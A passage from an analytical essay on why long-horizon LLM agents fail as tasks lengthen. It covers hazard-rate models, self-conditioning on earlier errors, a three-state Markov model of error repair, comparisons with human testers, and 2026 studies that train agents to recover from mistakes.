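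Keeping earlier reasoning can also help. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model calculate an MD5 checksum, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The model uses only about 5.5 billion of its parameters at a time, yet it succeeded when its reasoning stayed in context and its arithmetic was decided by vote. Deleting old reasoning probably helps when it contains mistakes and hurts when it contains results needed later.

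Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words models could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four, but DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the same model, managed over 100. This is one of the cleanest available comparisons of models that are the same size but trained differently.

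Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers all at once, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, and thinking helped a great deal here too. Larger thinking models still lasted for more turns than smaller ones when given ten words per turn.

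### When can self-conditioning make a task fail?

Self-conditioning can only affect success in tasks where an agent can still succeed after an error, though Sinha and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. If any error makes the task fail, self-conditioning can't change the outcome, because it leads to more errors only after the first one, when the task has already failed.

In the running-sum results, a run counts as failed for task accuracy after its first mistake, so self-conditioning can't have shortened any model's horizon. Larger models lasted longer because they made fewer errors when their history contained no mistakes.

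Suppose an agent works through 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each step, and self-conditioning raises that chance to 5% after the first error. Its chance of completing the task depends on how many errors the task allows:

| | Error rate stays at 1% | Error rate rises to 5% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| One error makes the task fail | 37% | 37% |
| Two errors make the task fail | 74% | 46% |

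For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labelled every step of 2,620 agent runs as correct or incorrect. After the first mistake, the agents recovered in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Uncorrected mistakes can therefore lead to more mistakes through self-conditioning, which could be one reason agents don't recover more often.

Real agent runs show signs of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs, looking for descriptions of agents repeating their mistakes. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of household tasks resembled self-conditioning. They had no runs with error-free histories to compare, so these figures don't show how many of the tasks would have succeeded without self-conditioning.

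*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) brings together more measurements. In repeated runs of one tool-use benchmark, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray from the standard path if the previous call had strayed, controlling for the model and the task. In one coding system, GPT-4 eventually got 90.5% of its edits right, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. An error might make the next one more likely, but a difficult stretch of a task could also cause both. Controlling for the task doesn't rule this out, because difficulty varies within a task.

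Errors that persist are also one proposed explanation for poor results on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and found that Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, compared with the 33% expected if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate. But averaged over all ten models, success fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same assumption gives about 34%. Success was slightly higher on the longest tasks, at 52.1%. The models attempted different tasks at each length, so these results have the same problem as METR's.

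### Can the error rate rise before the first error?

If self-conditioning can't affect the first error, any rise in the hazard before it must have another cause. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on tasks that repeat one operation many times. The models replaced each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They couldn't use tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

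A constant error rate didn't fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings, then dropped sharply as the strings got longer. With a 13-letter alphabet, it fell to 50% at 167 letters for GPT-5, 55 for Grok 4, 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models come from different companies, so the differences don't show the effect of size.

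For 14 of the 19 combinations, the best-fitting curve was a "stretched exponential", another name for the Weibull curve. The cumulative hazard grew faster than the length of the string, so κ was above 1, whereas it is below 1 in Hamilton's fits to METR's data. This supports Zhao's argument about mixed difficulty. Strings of the same length are about equally hard, so there are few especially hard ones to cause early failures and make the fitted hazard fall.

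Hou and colleagues suggest that errors at one position spread to others. But an answer with one wrong letter already counts as a failure, so further wrong letters can't lower the score. Errors could spread in the reasoning that thinking models write before they answer, where the models can still correct them. Alternatively, a longer string may be harder from the first letter, since the model sees all of it before it begins. In that case the prefix assumption fails, and a κ above 1 doesn't mean that the error rate rises along the string.

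Either way, shorter strings are disproportionately easier. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split the quantum-mechanics strings into parts, the length it could handle with 50% accuracy rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Splitting wouldn't have helped if the error rate had been constant, because the success rates of the parts would have multiplied to the success rate for the whole string.

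The pattern isn't universal. On the puzzles in *seqBench* (2025), success fell roughly exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, as it would if the risk of failure were the same at every step. The number of steps at which success dropped to 37% ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models therefore had very different base rates of failure, but their curves had much the same shape, as in Hamilton's account. However, these models also differ in more than size.

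### Size and late errors in a 400-step task

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) used the same four sizes of Qwen3 as Sinha and colleagues, with thinking turned off. The model processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and copy a code. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each component separately in 20 runs per size.

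| Size of Qwen3 | Runs with a counter error | Hazard of a duplicate-recognition error after step 173 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14 of 20 | Too few runs left to measure |
| 8 billion | 0 of 20 | 1.3% per step |
| 14 billion | 0 of 20 | 0.16% per step |
| 32 billion | 2 of 20 | 0.05% per step |

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models recognised duplicates much better than the 8-billion-parameter model, but the difference between the two larger models could be due to chance. Size didn't help with everything, because the largest model made counter errors that the two middle sizes avoided.

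In the main experiment, with the 8-billion-parameter model, the hazard of a duplicate-recognition error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Most of this rise came from the task getting harder. Codes that first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier can return only late in a run, and the more codes a model has seen, the more easily it can mistake a new one for an old one. For codes that returned after 5 or 40 steps, the model did no worse in the second half. Agents may face a similar problem in long projects, where later work depends on more and more earlier decisions.

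Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain this rise. When Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run, the rate of duplicate-recognition errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps in the first half to 5 in 385 in the second. A repeat on another machine gave similar numbers. But the result rests on very few errors, and Serval chose the analysis after seeing the data.

Larger models made too few errors to show whether they have the same late rise, but the pattern may change with size. Six of the 20 runs with the largest model had no error of any kind in 400 steps, and five had one within the first 25. Only two of the 20 runs with the 8-billion-parameter model fell into either group. If a model tends to fail either at the start or not at all, its hazard falls as the run goes on. The difference between the two models was significant under only the more lenient of Serval's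 two corrections for multiple tests.

Serval also inserted an error into the 8-billion-parameter model's history by adding 10 to its counter at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Sinha and colleagues would score each later step as correct, since the model still added one every time. An error can ruin a result without making the model more prone to new errors.

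In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step rose with the number of parameters among open models, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size accounts for about 13% of the variation. Average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, so most of the later steps followed an error. The decline could therefore reflect the effects of that first error more than a rising risk of making an error.

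### Do larger models fail less predictably?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They ran each model many times on the same question and divided its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the error due to its answers differing from run to run. They measured incoherence as the share of total error due to variance.

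Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If a small model's error is 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with 0.05 from each has an incoherence of 50%, although its variance is half the small model's.

Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and with the number of actions they took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. For Qwen3 models answering science questions, incoherence rose with reasoning length at nearly the same rate at every model size, even though the larger models got more questions right. This resembles Hamilton's finding, but unlike a hazard rate, incoherence doesn't show when in an attempt the model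 goes wrong.

On a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Accuracy improved with size at every difficulty, and fastest on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to find the lowest point of a mathematical function in many steps, each starting where the last ended. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to carry out a long sequence of steps consistently.

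Averaging answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, without affecting bias. This works for multiple-choice questions, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email often can't go back and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to keep growing over a long run unless the agent can correct it.

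## What could make an agent less likely to fail as a task goes on?

A steady ability to repair mistakes mainly lowers an agent's risk of failure at every point in a long task, which is the improvement Hamilton thinks larger models already bring. For that risk to keep falling as the task goes on, something about the agent or its task has to keep changing.

### A model with three states

Suppose an agent is in one of three states: on track, carrying an unrepaired error, or failed. While on track, it has a 2% chance of making an error at each step. An unrepaired error has a 10% chance per step of making the agent fail. One agent never repairs its errors, and another has a 30% chance per step of repairing an unrepaired error.

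| Steps completed | Hazard at the next step, no repair | Hazard at the next step, with repair | Not yet failed, no repair | Not yet failed, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 0.5% | 80% | 92% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 45% | 79% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 17% | 62% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2% | 39% |

Both hazards start near zero, because an agent has to make an error before it can fail. They rise as more of the surviving runs have open errors, then level off. Without repair, every error eventually becomes fatal, so the long-run hazard equals the error rate of 2%. With repair, an open error is three times as likely to be repaired as to become fatal, so a quarter of errors end in failure and the hazard settles at about 0.5%.

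Repair therefore cuts the long-run hazard to about a quarter of what it would be without repair, but the hazard never falls during a run. After the first few steps, an agent with repair has the same hazard as one that makes a quarter as many errors and repairs none.

Many benchmarks score a task only at the end, when an unrepaired error may count as a failure. Under that stricter rule, repair raises the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time about fourfold, from 34 to 136. Without repair, the success curve has exactly the constant hazard that Ord describes. With repair, the fitted hazard falls from 2% per step to 0.5% within about ten steps, because very short tasks leave no time to repair anything. A Weibull curve through the 80% and 50% horizons has κ = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models. But the fitted hazard doesn't fall any further after that early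 drop, and is the same at step 1,000 as at step 20.

"Repair" here includes cases where the agent never notices its mistake. An agent sometimes gets past an error, such as a detour through redundant web pages, just by carrying on with the task, so *When to Intervene?* (2026) records whether the agent recognized an error separately from whether it recovered.

Assuming a 30% chance of repairing an error at each step is also optimistic, since the agent would eventually repair three errors in four. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents recovered from only 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls. If an agent repaired three errors in ten, its long-run hazard would be about 1.3%.

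### Fitting such models to real agents

The three-state model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state. If such a chain has a finite number of states and its probabilities stay fixed, its hazard normally settles at a constant level, whatever those probabilities are. The hazard may fall on the way there, but it can't keep falling as a Weibull hazard with κ below 1 does.

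*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes a way to estimate such chains from logs of agents' runs. The method sorts steps into types, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often each type leads to each other type, to success or to failure. If Q is the table of probabilities for moving between unfinished states, and R lists the chance of succeeding at the next step from each state, the chance of succeeding within d steps is the entry for the starting state in

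(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) R,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a different curve from METR's. It rises with d, because it shows what happens when one task gets a larger budget of steps, not when the task gets longer.

Counting all the steps together assumes that the probabilities are the same early and late in a run. Tran-Truong and Le therefore add two checks. The first compares the predicted and actual times at which runs succeed. The second tests whether the last two steps predict the next one better than the last step alone. In simulations, the second check detected all 15 data sets in which the next step depended on the last two, and the first detected none of them.

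On seven simulated agent systems, the predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of those in runs held back from the fitting. But Markov chains generated the simulated runs, so this shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one. Tran-Truong and Le say it doesn't prove that actual agents behave this way. They recommend splitting the data when a check fails. Splitting it into early and late steps could show whether errors become rarer or repairs more common as agents work.

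Estimating the chance of repair is harder. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave small open models chains of tool calls, each using the result of the one before, and compared every call with a fixed answer key. After one wrong call, a model could not work out the values in the key. In all 580 cases where another call followed a wrong one, that call did not match the key either, but an agent that corrected itself 20% of the time would have produced the same result.

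The researchers fitted a statistical model with clean and "poisoned" states to estimate how much an earlier error hurts later calls. It gave confident estimates of 0.92 and 0.73 for two AI models, although the scoring rule had forced the true value to be exactly 1. They then rescored the same outputs, accepting any call that continued correctly from the value the AI model actually had. Under this scoring, an earlier error lowered accuracy by 15% in one model and 32% in the other, with wide error margins. A benchmark with a fixed answer key can therefore make agents look unable to repair errors when it can't detect the repairs.

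### What could keep the hazard falling

Most directly, an agent could make fewer errors as it learns about the task. After a day in an unfamiliar codebase, a programmer knows where things are and which tests are flaky. If an agent's error rate fell by 24% each time the number of completed steps doubled, its hazard would follow a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 for as long as the learning continued.

Getting better at repairing errors during a run can also lower the hazard, but only to a limited extent. In the three-state model, raising the chance of repair from 30% to 60% during a run lowers the hazard from 0.5% to about 0.3%. Even if the agent repaired every open error that didn't become fatal at the next step, the hazard would still be 0.2%. Lowering it further would require making fewer errors or making errors less dangerous.

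The hazard also falls if the main uncertainty comes at the start. Suppose the agent misreads its instructions in 30% of runs, so those runs begin with an open error. With the same 30% chance of repair per step, the hazard starts at 3% and drops to 0.5% within ten steps, as runs either recover from the misreading or fail because of it, and then stays flat. A longer decline would need a task whose difficult decisions mostly come early, such as a project with a design that is hard to choose but routine to carry out.

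Checking intermediate results can keep the risk of failure from rising as a task goes on. If a perfect check followed every ten steps and the agent repaired every error it found, each block of ten would start without errors and be as risky as the first. The risk would fall from one block to the next only if the checked results also made later work easier or safer. Tests that a programmer writes in the first hour can do this, because they also catch mistakes made hours later.

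Real checks miss some errors. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that builds computer simulations in steps and commits each result after checking it, so that it can work with a limited context. Eight faults passed the check at their own step and were found only through evidence from later steps. The agent repaired seven by going back, correcting the fault and rebuilding whatever depended on it. The eighth repair damaged the simulation and ended the run. The one other failed run contained a second fault that the agent never detected. The agent has to rebuild more when more work depends on a hidden fault, so late repairs are likely to be harder than early ones.

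### What pushes the hazard up

A longer task gives the agent more context to handle. Noorain and colleagues measured the effect of this by giving models a corrected history. With that history, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 70% of its calls right in one-call tasks and 54% in eight-call tasks. With its own uncorrected history, it got only 17% right in the eight-call tasks. The drop from 54% to 17% shows how far one error can spread rather than how many new errors the model made, because the answer key counted almost everything after the first error as wrong.

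Later steps may also depend on more accumulated information, as in Serval's duplicate-recognition task, where the model had more and more codes to remember.

Hidden errors make the hazard rise even if the agent makes mistakes at a constant rate, because the agent becomes more likely to be carrying an old mistake as the task goes on. If an open error in the three-state model has only a 1% chance per step of becoming fatal and the agent never repairs it, the hazard is 0.2% after ten steps, 0.6% after 50 and 0.8% after 100.

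*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found long delays of this kind in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the main set of runs, the error that led to failure typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the visible failure came after another two-thirds of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. The agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs but never fully removed the error. They often planned a new action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

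These figures show how an error can persist after an agent changes its plan. They are a poor guide to how often agents repair errors in general, because the sample left out successful runs. The labels also came from an AI model, Claude, and nobody has yet compared them with a second set made by people.

An agent's final step may not show that it made an error earlier. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* calls a failure silent when the last step is correct but the task is still unsolved. Checking only the latest step would miss such a failure.

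Repair may also become less likely the further an agent strays. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares runs with the sequence of tool calls that successful runs usually follow, and reports that the chance of recovery falls steadily the further a run departs from that sequence. In the three-state model, lowering the chance of repair from 30% to 10% per step would double the long-run hazard to about 1%. The hazard would fall only if learning during the task outweighed all these effects.

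### Why the human curve might fall more slowly

Hamilton takes the low human κ of 0.37 as a sign that people are better at correcting errors. But in the three-state model, a constant ability to correct errors lowers κ only slightly. His other explanation, that people rarely fail after the first few minutes, is closer to early uncertainty. Learning on the job would also be consistent with the low κ.

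One more mundane explanation for the human results, which Ord pointed out, is that METR's testers varied in ability. Suppose every tester has a constant hazard, with a half-life of ten hours for half of them and 27 minutes for the rest. Together they succeed on 50% of 90-minute tasks and 22% of twelve-hour tasks, which matches the observed rates even though no tester's hazard falls during a task. The gap between the two groups is very large, however, so differences in skill probably explain the results only in combination with differences in the tasks.

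Some testers may also have given up. If they did so equally often at every task length, the curve would flatten, but about 44% would have had to quit for this alone to produce the human results. If they gave up more often on long tasks, the curve would become steeper instead. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that METR set an eight-hour limit for people but not for agents. This limit would also make the curve steeper, because it makes the human results on the longest tasks look worse, so it can't explain why they are so good.

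METR's way of measuring task length could matter more. It counted only successful attempts, so a task that most testers fail but a few experts finish in 20 minutes is recorded as a 20-minute task, and the failures make people look unreliable on short tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) instead adjusted the estimated length for the human success rate where the data were available. Applying that adjustment before comparing κ for people and agents would probably make the human curve steeper, though it could change the agents' curves too.

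### Subtasks instead of time

Another explanation is that an agent fails when it meets a subtask it hasn't learned to do. As in Ord's chain of subtasks, the time a task takes a human is a rough measure of how many subtasks it has. If an agent can't do 2% of the subtasks in a field, it completes about half of all tasks with 34 subtasks. It fails more often on longer tasks because they contain more subtasks, not because it gets tired or confused as it works.

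On this account, the base rate improves mainly because developers train models on more data from related work. A success curve can also flatten without any change in how the agent behaves during a task. Long tasks may repeat the same kinds of subtask, and an agent that completes a subtask once can probably complete similar ones later. If doubling a task's length added only about 52% more distinct subtasks, the success curve would have κ = 0.6. The curve could also flatten because long tasks may offer more ways to succeed, and because even short tasks require the agent to understand the instructions.

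But if an agent either could or couldn't do each subtask, repeated runs of a task would always have the same outcome. About a sixth of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data have mixed results, so chance or repair must play some part. The account also doesn't easily explain why agents do better when they reason for longer, since longer reasoning adds no training data. Perhaps extra reasoning helps with subtasks at the edge of an agent's ability.

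### Do agents need to learn on the job?

Some commentators argue that κ depends on a model's architecture and won't reach human levels until AI systems can learn continually. People update their long-term memory as they work, but a current model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so it has to keep whatever it learns in its context or in notes it can read later. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also described continual learning as a missing ingredient in current models, though he was not discussing κ.

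Changing the weights is a plausible way to lower the hazard, but the argument doesn't show that it is the only way. An agent can also write down what it has discovered, save tests and consult its earlier results. The model that calculated an MD5 checksum relied on its earlier results with no change to its weights. But that task had known rules, so it doesn't show that a model can learn an unfamiliar job.

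Using κ as evidence is also problematic because agents with fixed weights already have κ below 1. If their hazard can't fall without continual learning, something else must have produced those values, perhaps the mix of easy and hard tasks. That could also partly explain the κ measured for humans.

Replacing the agent partway through a task would be a more direct test. If an agent becomes safer by learning as it works, a fresh replacement should do worse. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the task takes a person 160 hours. One agent could attempt all of it, or ten could each do 16 hours' worth in turn, with perfect handovers:

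| Hazard within the task | One agent succeeds | Ten agents in turn succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 0.002% | 33% |

Real handovers lose information and may also drop old mistakes, so researchers would have to give both arrangements the same notes and checks. Hou and colleagues found that splitting strings of symbols into parts helped, as expected if the risk of failure rises during a task. But a model can learn little from one part of such a string that would help it with the next. The same experiment on an unfamiliar codebase would be a fairer test of whether agents learn as they work.

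## Does training agents to repair their own mistakes reduce late failures?

Training can make agents better at repairing mistakes. In four studies from 2026, researchers trained models on situations where something had already gone wrong, and the models then repaired more errors and completed more tasks. But repair worked best soon after a mistake, and the studies provide little evidence that the training helps more on long tasks than on short ones.

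### Why agents learn so little about repair

The idea behind this training is older than AI agents. In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues described a problem they called exposure bias. A language model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue from words it generated itself, including bad ones. To address this, they had the model write whole sequences during training and rewarded the good ones. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach models to correct their own answers. Training a model to imitate example corrections worked poorly, partly because the mistakes in the examples weren't the ones it would make itself, so they used reinforcement learning on the model's own first and second attempts.

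Training data for agents has the same gap. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven earlier data sets for agents that operate a computer or phone. Four contain only perfect runs. Only one includes explicit corrections. Each correction comes right after a single artificial error, and the runs average fewer than four steps.

Reinforcement learning ought to close this gap, because an agent that practises on its own gets into trouble of its own making. But it has to stumble on a way out before training can reinforce it. In a common form of this training, the model attempts each task several times, and the training strengthens the actions in the attempts that did better than average. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, show that if the model chooses the right repair with probability p, the expected push towards that repair is

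p × (w − w̄),

where w is the training signal for the repair and w̄ is the average signal over everything the model might do. If p is one in a thousand, the push is only a thousandth of the difference in signal, and the repair turns up in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. If all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward and there is no push at all.

Distillation, in which a teacher model scores each word the student writes, has the same weakness when the student trains only on its own attempts. In one study, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Its failure rate on held-out tasks fell from 79% to 56%, but failures that followed a decisive mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The median probability of the exact actions that had been its mistakes dropped from 99.9% to under 0.001%, but the right action still had a probability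 below 1% at every one of those points. Of the 72 tasks the model had originally failed after such a mistake, it failed about seven in ten again, and in about half of the 72 it repeated the same kind of mistake.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) similarly found that after ordinary reinforcement learning, a model made fewer errors but repaired about the same share of them as before.

### Preventing a mistake and recovering from it

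ALFWorld includes a program that calculates the shortest route to finishing a task from any situation. He et al. call an action a pivotal mistake if it makes that route longer or the task impossible. They tested Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and 59% of the failed runs contained such a mistake. The first one typically came between turns 8 and 12 of a possible 30. Larger models didn't always do better. In order of size, the three models failed 111, 70 and 81 of the 140 tasks.

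The researchers then restarted 72 of the 8-billion-parameter model's failed runs at the first pivotal mistake. The model succeeded 8% of the time with no help and 59% of the time when the researchers replaced the mistake with the right action. When they left the mistake in but dictated the next two actions, it succeeded 58% of the time. Repairing the mistake promptly therefore worked about as well as avoiding it. On their own, though, the models rarely found a repair, and they typically used another 18 to 21 turns before failing.

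PivotOPD adds training in both prevention and recovery to ordinary reinforcement learning. A teacher model reads each finished run, picks out up to five turns where the agent may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. The agent then gets this action as a hint, and the training uses its hinted behaviour in two ways:

- For prevention, the training returns to the turn with the mistake. It compares how likely the agent finds its own recorded response with and without the hint, and moves the unhinted agent towards the hinted one.
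- For recovery, the training starts from the situation after the mistake. The hinted agent writes a new response, and the agent learns to produce that response without the hint.

The hinted agent writes the recovery responses, so the right action appears often enough to learn from. Suppose the hint raises the probability of the right action from 0.1% to 80%. With signals capped at 5, as in PivotOPD, the push towards that action is at least 4.0. Training only on the unhinted agent's choices would give a push of at most 0.01.

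To measure recovery, He and colleagues had differently trained versions of Qwen3-8B continue from the same 72 mistakes, eight times each:

| Training | Runs that recovered | Mistakes with more recoveries than the untrained model | Mistakes with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | – | – |
| Standard distillation | 20.3% | 20 | 4 |
| Prevention only | 45.8% | 47 | 6 |
| Prevention and recovery | 72.7% | 60 | 0 |

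The last two rows give the fairest test of recovery training, which cut the share of mistakes that ended in failure from 54% to 27%. Prevention alone also helped a good deal with recovery, which makes sense because an agent that has just made a mistake can often still finish if it avoids making another. However, the second and third rows differ in more than prevention, because the standard distillation run did not include the ordinary reinforcement learning.

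Recovery training had a much smaller effect on overall success in the one direct comparison on held-out ALFWorld tasks. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the success rate was 72.5% with prevention training alone and 73.7% with both. Recovery training alone reached only 64.7%. One likely reason for the small gain is that an agent that makes few mistakes has little to repair. Recovery training mattered more on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it raised the same student's best validation score by 21.5 points.

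He and colleagues also report a gain of 3.2 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They used only the prevention part of the training there, so the gain doesn't show whether recovery training works. The teacher reviewed only the final action of a failed run, so no turns were left to practise recovery.

### Fewer errors or more repairs?

Li and Cai tried to measure separately how often an agent makes errors and how often it repairs them. They had an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, mark every clear error in Qwen3-8B's runs on two benchmarks and note whether the agent later repaired it. The benchmarks were BFCL-v3, which tests sequences of function calls over several turns of conversation, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

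Before further training, 84% of the runs contained an error, and about one step in five was wrong. The model repaired 19% of its errors. It repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that had any, and in 3% of such runs on τ²-bench.

ReflectPO searches the agent's own runs for places to practise repair. One is a fork, where two attempts at a task start the same way and then diverge. Another is a loop, where the agent repeats actions and gets the same results. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, and the agent resumes the run from a saved copy of the environment. The training signal is the difference in reward between the new ending and the old one. As in PivotOPD, the agent learns from the new ending with the hint removed.

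Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ReflectPO made errors even rarer and raised the share of errors the agent repaired by 2.5 percentage points, a small improvement from about 19%. The unrepaired share would fall from roughly 81% to 79%, so if the agent made as many errors as before, it would leave only about 3% fewer unrepaired.

The average score over the two benchmarks rose more than this would suggest, from 39.6% to 41.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 45.4% with ReflectPO. The rise from 41.3% to 45.4% corresponds to a cut in cumulative hazard of about 11%. Roughly half of that cut came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, which reached 43.2% without any practice at repair. The other half came from the practice runs, which probably helped more by teaching the agent to avoid errors than by teaching it to repair them. The agent may also have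 learned to repair the errors that mattered most, which a simple count would miss.

Training on failures doesn't always help. Li and Cai also tested Fission-GRPO, an earlier method that gives the model diagnostic feedback on its failed runs during training. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score to 42.0%, but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 33.2% to 32.0%.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

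In ALFWorld, the agent practises recovery in the first turn or two after a mistake. But agents working on a computer often save a wrong value and then use it in later steps. In one run that Hu and colleagues collected, an agent miscounted the ten award categories in a document as nine and ordered nine trophies.

The researchers gathered 619 failed runs by six agents in a simulated personal workspace with up to 17 applications. They knew the correct value at every stage of each task, so they could trace a failure back to the step where it began. The median error took 17 steps to become visible. In 60% of the runs where the error became visible at all, it did so only at the final step.

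For the test, Hu and colleagues replayed each failed run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error, then handed control back to an agent without warning it about the error. This gave 2,250 starting points. They measured whether the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was a problem with the earlier work, and whether it completed the task in at least one of three runs (Pass@3).

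The researchers created the training data from failures on 377 other tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, tried to finish each task from a point after the error, with a hint about which step was wrong. It got up to 24 attempts, with increasingly explicit hints. If all of those attempts failed, a stronger model made one attempt. The researchers kept a repair only if a program confirmed that the task was complete. They then removed the hints and trained the model to imitate 8,577 of these repairs.

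On average, the trained model noticed 35.2% of the errors in its predecessor's failed runs, up from 19.9%. Its results depended on how long ago the error had happened:

| Steps since the error | Noticed the error, before and after training | Completed the task, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% → 41.5% | 1.2% → 4.7% |
| 5 | 21.4% → 37.0% | 0% → 3.5% |
| 10 | 23.9% → 38.6% | 0% → 2.7% |
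| 15 | 18.5% → 34.2% | 0% → 1.8% |
| 20 | 14.3% → 30.8% | 0% → 0% |
| 25 | 15.6% → 29.0% | 0% → 0% |

Training made the model better at noticing errors by a similar amount at every distance, but the gain in completed tasks shrank and then disappeared as the distance grew. One reason may be that agents saw only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps they could no longer see the original error and had to infer it from its effects. The trained model still earned more partial credit than the untrained one at every distance.

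A true success rate of a few percent could easily show up as zero here, because the 571 starting points from this model's failures average only 95 per row, with fewer in the lower rows. The rows also contain different failures, since only an error that had stayed hidden for 25 steps could appear in the last one.

Noticing an error helped only a little. Averaged over the six original agents, runs in which the agent acknowledged the problem succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for other runs. If that difference held for the trained model, a 15-percentage-point increase in the share of errors it noticed would raise its success rate by only about half a point. Agents often recognised that something was wrong but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

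This is a poor result for late failures, because they often come from errors the agent made much earlier and never fixed, which the training helped least to repair. An agent that learns to repair only fresh errors may also fix about the same share of them throughout a task. As in the three-state model, its hazard would then be lower but wouldn't keep falling.

### Repairs compared with successful runs

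Any extra training on similar tasks might have helped, so Hu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks:

| Training data | Noticed earlier errors | Completed tasks after an error | Completed MyPCBench tasks | Completed Odysseys tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
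| Repairs | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

In the last two columns, the agent began each task with no earlier error. The researchers built their longer tasks from those in MyPCBench, while Odysseys uses live websites that were not part of the training. On both benchmarks, training on the repairs helped more than training on the successful runs.

The largest gain was therefore on tasks where the model inherited no error. The model may have learned to catch its own errors immediately, when they are easiest to repair, or it may have made fewer errors. Hu and colleagues did not count the errors it made on these tasks, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

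The repairs may also have taught the model more about the tasks themselves. Each repair starts at a point from which an agent went on to fail and shows how to finish the task, sometimes with help from a stronger model. Ordinary successful runs may contain fewer examples of the difficult parts. A control trained on successful runs through the same parts would have been a fairer comparison.

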